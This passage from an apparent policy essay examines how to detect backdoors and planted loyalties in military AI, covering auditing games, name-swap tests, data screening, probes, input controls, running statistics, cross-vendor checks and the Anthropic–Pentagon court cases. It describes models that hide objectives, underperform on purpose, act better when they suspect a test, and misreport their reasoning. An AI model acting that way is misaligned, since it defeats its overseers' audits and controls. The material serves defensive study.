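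Swapping the politician helped resolve this. On the 7-billion-weight model, with the auditor at level 5, three of Petri's four scores were higher for the true principal than for four other politicians. The static methods detected the loyalty in 18% of replies about the true principal and 4–8% of replies about the others, with 50 replies for each politician. By the formula above, reliably distinguishing 18% from 8% takes about 175 replies, so that comparison is suggestive at best. When Petri knew the principal but not the condition, the swap showed no meaningful difference. Swapping can therefore confirm a well-informed suspicion, but it was a poor way to find new suspects on these models.

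### Screening the training data

Auditors who have the training data can look for the loyalty there. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each of three training sets for how concerning they were, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
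| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision fell because the sets contained fewer poisoned conversations, while the number of false alarms stayed at two. A random sample of 100 conversations from each set would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them. The counts are tiny, but the screener did well compared with the zeros above, given that it received no description of the loyalty.

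Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, but at two false alarms per 100, a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms for someone to read. Their poisoned conversations also openly encouraged violence, whereas examples of an agent drawing up slightly unfair rosters would look like ordinary staff work. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss all 250 of the documents that are enough to create a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box tests probably need to be combined with data screening and white-box audits.

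### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team hides something in a model and other teams try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025. Their model pursued high scores from the system that graded it, and they had trained it not to reveal this. Three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

According to Lamerton and Roger, sparse autoencoders could recover the objective, but direct questioning under realistic conditions never recovered it. Kwon and colleagues call the results of direct questioning mixed. In another game that year, the hidden flaw was that models deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify those models.

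People can play such a game only once, because they then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used a language-model investigator that can start afresh each time. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model covering 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and used further training to remove most of the models' admissions of these behaviours. The investigator questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses. Under the study's generous rule, it succeeded if any guess was right.

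| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper | The target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | The target continues an answer begun for it | 51.6% |
| Any of those three, without a helper | | 34.5–35.0% |
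| Petri summaries | The investigator reads reports of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The investigator benefited most from the helper model, which wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. Without instructions to use the text-completion tool, the investigator didn't use it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering hurt the investigation because it led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them.

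One of the hidden behaviours resembles an allegiance. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. With a helper and user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed whom it had learned to favour. An auditor could use the same method on a staff agent and check whose aides appear repeatedly in the messages it writes.

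White-box tools helped somewhat on the easiest models, where their average success rate was 46.9% against 40.2% for chat alone. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they did slightly worse than chat. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations of the behaviour and then received that stronger training, which is roughly how a competent plotter would train a model. On these, no tool, white-box or not, added more than about two percentage points. The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might use the same tools better.

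### Special treatment and deliberation

A standing allegiance should leave some trace in the model's internal activity even when it isn't affecting the output. An agent that looks for chances to help the general has to work out, for each task, whether he has a stake in it and whether helping is safe. If it decides against helping, the roster comes out fair, but the network has still made those assessments. An auditor with access to the internal activity might find signs that the model is considering the general during a task that has no visible connection with him.

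Kwon and colleagues define the target as whether the model gives one entity a special status in guiding its actions, compared with similar entities. Auditors could record the model's activity as it handles the same task for 50 generals and look for one who stands out. But people stand out for many reasons, including fame, so it may be hard to tell loyalty from mere knowledge. Kwon and colleagues also warn that a narrow loyalty, which works more like a reflex, may leave a fainter mark.

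A small experiment suggests that a standing allegiance leaves detectable marks in a model. *LoyalLens* (2vane) compared a loyal model with a control model whose training data differed by only about 120 words or pieces of words. A probe distinguished the two perfectly (AUROC 1.00), even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. This worked in two model families, on models with fewer than 2 billion weights. But a probe built for one principal did not work for another, and the method requires the matched control model, which anyone who planted an allegiance would be unlikely to provide.

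2vane also tried to separate favouring a principal in general from acting for the principal's sake. The method fits a line to the model's decisions as the principal's stake in them grows. The height of the line shows whether the model favours the principal in general, and the slope shows whether it favours them more when they have more to gain. The slope corresponds to *λ*, the weight on the principal's advantage in the allegiance formula. The test models favoured the principal in general, but not more when the principal had more to gain, so they were further from a true standing allegiance than their perfect detection score might suggest.

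Auditors can also vary the stakes in a wargame, which doesn't require access to the weights. If the agent favours the general as much in disputes about parking spaces as in disputes about command of the capital's garrison, it may just have a high opinion of him. It is more worrying if the favouritism grows with what he stands to gain.

Reading the model's written reasoning is easier than reading its internal activity, but it can mislead. *Value Leakage* describes an experiment in which models had to estimate how many spots all the world's giraffes have, after being told that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Claude models often revised their figures until they reached the side that sent the money, while repeatedly writing that they were giving an honest estimate. Qwen models more often said openly what they were doing. A staff agent could similarly write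 that it had ignored personalities and still favour the general.

### Models that suspect a test

These methods depend on the model behaving in the audit as it would in service. In the earlier guard unit example, the loyal agent's best choice in a supervised test was to refuse, because otherwise it risked being discovered. If the model behaves perfectly for both generals whenever it suspects a test, the swap will show no difference. Banerjee and Aarne therefore expect biases to become much harder to detect once models can scheme.

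Auditors need many more runs if the agent recognises even some of them as tests. If it recognises half and behaves well in those, a real gap of five percentage points shrinks to two and a half in the results, and the number of runs needed per arm rises from 680 to about 2,500. If it recognises nine in ten, the number rises to nearly 58,000.

There is some direct evidence that suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. *Value Leakage* found that the bias fell on average when a note before the giraffe question and others like it said that this was an evaluation, even though nobody had trained the models to hide anything. The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to what they suspected, since most recognised the bet as an attempt to manipulate them but only the open-weight ones called it a test. Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary, mentioned the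 possibility of a test in about 5% of answers. Newer models mention it far more often, particularly in scenarios that look like safety evaluations, and a model might also suspect a test without writing that down.

Auditors can measure the effect by running the swap with and without such a note. If the agent stops favouring the general when it reads that it is under evaluation, its ordinary test results probably understate the problem. This wouldn't prove that anyone had planted a loyalty, because untampered models react the same way.

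The choice of scenario may matter more. A simulated coup looks like a test, and an agent secretly loyal to a general would expose itself at once by obeying the general there. The agent has much less reason to hold back when drawing up a duty roster, because the task looks routine and no single roster is incriminating. Auditors could build their swaps from real old paperwork, changing only the names. An agent cautious enough to draw up fair rosters even then would pass, but it would also have to give up most of the small favours that make a standing allegiance useful to a plotter before the coup.

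## How to catch either one in a force already in service

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test may pass every audit, but in service it has to do real work. A plotter who relies on a codeword must eventually send it. A model that helps a general before a coup has to do so through real postings and fuel deliveries, which the ministry can record.

### Controlling what reaches the model

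A codeword has to reach the agent in some input, such as an order, an email it opens, a file name or a message from another agent. Orders are usually protected by digital signatures. The sender's device combines the message with a secret key to produce a number, and software that screens the agent's incoming orders checks that number with a matching public key. If someone altered the message or sent it without the secret key, the check fails and the software discards the message before the model reads it.

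Signatures would stop a rival who had stolen the codeword but had no key. A garrison commander who was himself the plotter could still send the codeword in a validly signed order, though the signature would prove who sent the order. The ministry could also require a second officer's signature on any order that moves armed vehicles. But most of what a staff agent reads isn't orders. A signature on a supply spreadsheet shows where the file came from, which only helps if the source is trustworthy.

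A stricter method is to ban free text. Suppose vehicles accept orders only on a form with 20 possible actions, 10,000 map squares and a start time to the minute. Nobody can type a codeword into the form, but a plotter could have trained the model to react to one odd combination, such as a patrol of a certain square at 03:17. There are 288 million possible combinations (20 × 10,000 × 1,440), which would take 288 days to test at a million a day. Limiting start times to quarter-hours would cut the number to 19.2 million and the search to under three weeks, making it practical to search exhaustively for a single-order trigger. This method suits vehicles much better than staff agents, which have to read ordinary documents.

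For those documents, a second model could reword each message to remove any codeword before the agent sees it. This could miss triggers based on meaning, as well as triggers hidden in names, times or grid references, which the rewording has to leave unchanged. A monitor can also be corrupted. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

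Davidson suggests another defence against unknown passwords. The defender trains several known passwords into the model, then a master password that overrides them all. The defender keeps the master password in the model's instructions for as long as the model is in service, and it might override the plotter's password too. So far this is only a proposed experiment.

All these checks work only if the model in service is the one the auditors examined. Davidson suspects that AI companies can't yet reliably stop somebody from swapping a widely used model for another. If so, a plotter wouldn't need to poison any training data. Vehicles and servers should therefore check the fingerprints of both the weights and the standing instructions every time they start.

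### When the trigger is in the scene

Signature checks can't screen the physical objects in front of a camera. A target recogniser has to process whatever is there, so an emblem on a truck reaches it without passing through any channel the ministry controls.

The ministry can withhold some information from a model. For example, a vehicle that only has to keep its distance from a convoy needs relative positions, but not the date or its own coordinates. Blurring the image might hide a small emblem, but it would also make distant vehicles harder to recognise. A second type of sensor may be more useful, because paint that is obvious to an ordinary camera can be faint in a thermal image. But the ministry can't withhold the city's identity from an agent that plans the defence of the capital.

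Requiring signed requests and rewording them does nothing against a standing allegiance, because the model doesn't need a hidden trigger to act on it. Even a routine request for next week's duty roster, signed and reworded, gives a model loyal to a faction everything it needs.

Inputs are still worth storing, because if a backdoor fires, the trigger is probably somewhere in them. Investigators can replay the message in a simulator, cut it in half, see which half still causes the behaviour, then repeat with that half. Ten rounds would isolate one word among a thousand, although a trigger made of two separate pieces would take longer. Knowing one trigger would also help the ministry remove any other backdoors in the model.

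### Counting who benefits

Service records can show how often an agent's decisions favour the general's side. For each decision, the ministry would store the request, the options, the agent's choice and who gained from it. But the records don't show what a sound agent would have done, which is the baseline that Lamerton and Roger's definition of a loyalty requires.

One approach is to count only decisions where the options were evenly balanced, so that a fair agent would pick the general's candidate half the time. The ministry can't just run an ordinary significance test every Monday, because given enough Mondays a fair agent will fail one. A running score avoids the problem. To look for an agent that picks the general's candidate 55% of the time, the score changes after each decision by:

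*ln(0.55 / 0.50) = +0.095* if the general's candidate wins

*ln(0.45 / 0.50) = −0.105* if the other candidate wins

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. A fair agent whose decisions are independent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching that score. With 25 generals and a separate score for each, the chance of any false alarm is at most 2.5%. An agent that favours the general 55% of the time gains about 0.005 per decision, so it would take roughly 1,400 decisions to catch. A score designed for 60% favouritism would catch an agent with that bias in about 340 decisions.

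The test's weak point is its assumption that the candidates are evenly balanced. If the general's candidates are slightly better than the others, so that a fair agent would choose them 53% of the time, the score drifts upwards and even a fair agent eventually sets off the alarm. After an alarm, auditors should rerun the actual files with the names swapped before anybody accuses the general.

A body outside the chain of command, perhaps parliament's own auditors, should also hold a copy of the records, because someone in the general's faction could edit them. Computing the score also requires a list of which officers belong to which faction, and someone could use that list to carry out a purge.

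These records can't reveal a backdoor that has never been triggered. Until it receives the codeword, a backdoored model produces the same record as a sound one, so ten years without an incident don't make a backdoor any less likely. They are slightly more informative if the trigger is a natural condition, such as a place or a date, because it may have occurred in that time. The records would also miss a model loyal to a faction if it did the faction no favours before the coup.

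### Comparing models from different vendors

Banerjee argues that planted loyalties are uncorrelated across developers. A loyalty exists only where somebody has planted it, and one person is unlikely to get into every leading AI company. A government that suspects one vendor could therefore give the same problem to models from several vendors and have them check each other's work. He thinks accidental misalignment is different, because if alignment is very hard, all the companies may fail at it.

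Comparing how different vendors' models respond to the same order can expose a backdoor triggered by a codeword or an emblem, or a standing allegiance, even if no one knows which to look for. If a codeword makes the guard unit's agent decide to clear parliament, two other vendors' models that read the same order should still refuse. When the models disagree, the unit's vehicles stay where they are until an officer decides.

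Sound models also disagree, so if a force makes 10,000 decisions a day and they differ on 5% of them, officers would face 500 disagreements a day and would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to require agreement only for rare and serious acts, such as opening fire or moving armed units towards the capital. A single disagreement over two closely matched candidates means very little, but over many postings the choices of the other vendors' models provide the missing baseline. If those models choose the general's candidates 53% of the time, the running score should use 53% as the rate expected of a fair agent.

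The ministry also has to decide what happens when the models disagree. If any model can block an action, one corrupted model can paralyse the force, which may be what the plotter wants. Requiring two of three models to agree prevents that but lets two corrupted models outvote a sound one.

All of this depends on the models being independent. Suppose a plotter has a 2% chance of having corrupted each of three vendors' models. If those chances are independent, the probability that all three are corrupted is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If there is also a 0.5% chance that the plotter has corrupted a labelling contractor that all three vendors use, the probability rises to about 0.5%, more than 600 times as high. Pretraining on text from the same websites, or one vendor training on another's output, could have a similar effect.

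Banerjee himself names two cases where comparison fails. One person might compromise every leading company, or one company might pull so far ahead that no other company's model is good enough to check its work. He thinks the second is more likely than not.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. For intelligence agencies, American law similarly calls for model contract terms that encourage competition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). But buying from several vendors doesn't automatically let a ministry compare their models. If one company's model directs the fleet and another's drafts emails, they never face the same decision.

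### Watching the next model

A staff agent with a factional allegiance could show favouritism in any of its many tasks. But to outlast the agent's replacement, the allegiance has to pass to its successor, which can happen only through the training data, the grading, the training code or the written principles. Forethought fears that an allegiance could pass through several generations of models before it reaches the military, but anyone watching the training of successors would have a chance to stop it at each generation.

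Davidson wants AI companies to keep tamper-proof logs of all training data. A ministry could also mark everything its fielded agent wrote, such as image labels and mission summaries, before using any of it to train a new model. It could then train two small test models, one with that material and one without, and run name swaps on both. A clear difference would point to the agent, although a weak influence might go undetected.

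Banerjee would monitor the staff instead. He expects an attacker to have an automated AI researcher do the technical work, and thinks the attacker's instructions would be hard to disguise because they must be specific enough to follow and written in something close to ordinary language. Reading staff chat logs is much easier than monitoring a very capable AI. His reasoning seems right for the first time an allegiance is planted, if the attacker uses the company's logged systems. But once a loyal model exists, it can pass on its allegiance without further instructions.

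A simple backdoor may reappear in the next model if the same poisoned files stay in the archive, even though it has no goal of reproducing itself, so that data is still worth screening. A ministry that buys finished models can do very little of this screening unless its contract gives it access to the vendor's training records.

### After a find

A plotter who hears that investigators have found the backdoor may decide to use it immediately. The ministry's first step should therefore be to remove the agent's authority to move vehicles or issue orders, as quietly as possible. It should also save the weights, instructions and logs before anyone overwrites them. After that it has three options:

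| Response | What it achieves | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Stops that model from acting | Whether its replacement has the same flaw |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Restores a working system quickly | Whether the earlier version was clean |
| Retrain | Keeps most of the model's skills | Whether the behaviour has gone or is only dormant |

Withdrawing a model can be slow. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in March 2026, it gave its components 180 days to remove the company's products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Nobody had found a planted behaviour in that case, and finding one would justify moving faster. Still, the deadline gives some idea of how deeply a model can become embedded in two years.

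Before rolling back to an earlier version, the ministry needs to know when the model was corrupted. If investigators know the codeword, they can find out easily. They type it into an archived version from the middle of the period, then repeat the test in whichever half must contain the first corrupted version, so 24 monthly versions need about five tests. This assumes that the backdoor persisted once planted, but some backdoors have faded and returned. For an allegiance, each test would require a full set of name swaps, with hundreds or thousands of runs. If the oldest archived version is also corrupted, the ministry has no clean version to restore.

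Retraining is the least certain option, because hidden behaviours sometimes survive it. The safest way to retrain is to go back to a version of the model from before the corruption and train it again on checked data, which is possible only if the vendor kept full records. The vendor would also have to re-vet everyone who had access to the training. Banerjee thinks a second training run is much more trustworthy if investigators have identified and removed the attacker, but he is less confident when the attacker is a foreign state, because states are hard to eject from a network.

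### What the Anthropic case established

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic put the question of vendor tampering before two courts. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations, and that a black box under its control could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* quotes a similar claim from a court filing that month. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's reply that it has no kill switch, that it cannot see its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and that the Pentagon can test them before deployment. Government lawyers then focused instead on the risk that the company might deliver a poisoned new version.

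The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. It found no dispute that deployed Claude models are static and that Anthropic cannot alter them. It also found no dispute that changing a model means training a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before use. The court found no articulable basis for suspecting covert sabotage. The judge also remarked that many defence IT vendors could, if they wanted to, try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection.

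In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a different and broader law. Anthropic had argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that Congress designed that law to thwart intentional sabotage by hostile actors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges disagreed and held that the law requires no bad motive. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

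Neither court found that Anthropic had planted anything. Their accounts are compatible on the technical point that once a model is running on the military's own systems, the vendor can influence it only through the next version. The district court noted that the government's record did not include an explanation of why testing would fail to find hidden biases. Research on backdoors and loyalties gives several reasons why testing might fail, and they apply to every vendor.

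The law in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a national security system. A backdoor planted by a hostile vendor would fit that definition well. But the power to exclude a supplier belongs to the defense secretary, who must notify congressional committees. That power would be of little use against a plot led by the secretary or the president.

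### Current American rules

The main requirements are in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect in December 2025. Section 1512 required the Pentagon to produce a security policy for all its AI systems within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The policy must address risks including data poisoning and unauthorised access, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation.

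Section 1513 orders a security framework for the AI the Pentagon buys. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, says the framework covers subjects including supply chain risks, adversarial tampering and incident reporting. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* explains that the Pentagon must write the framework into its contracting rules. This could give a ministry-style buyer the contractual access it otherwise lacks. But the Pentagon must weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws.

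Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the threat as nation-state adversaries. Many of the same precautions would hinder a domestic faction, but people writing guidance with foreign spies in mind may well trust the senior insiders best placed to plant an allegiance.

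Statute requires a policy and a framework, so the January memo's waiver board cannot cancel those requirements. It is less clear whether the board could waive the detailed rules the Pentagon writes to meet them.

Congress may add to these rules in the 2027 act. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). An earlier proposal from a House Armed Services subcommittee included a framework for rapidly deploying new AI models and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would help units learn of problems found by others.
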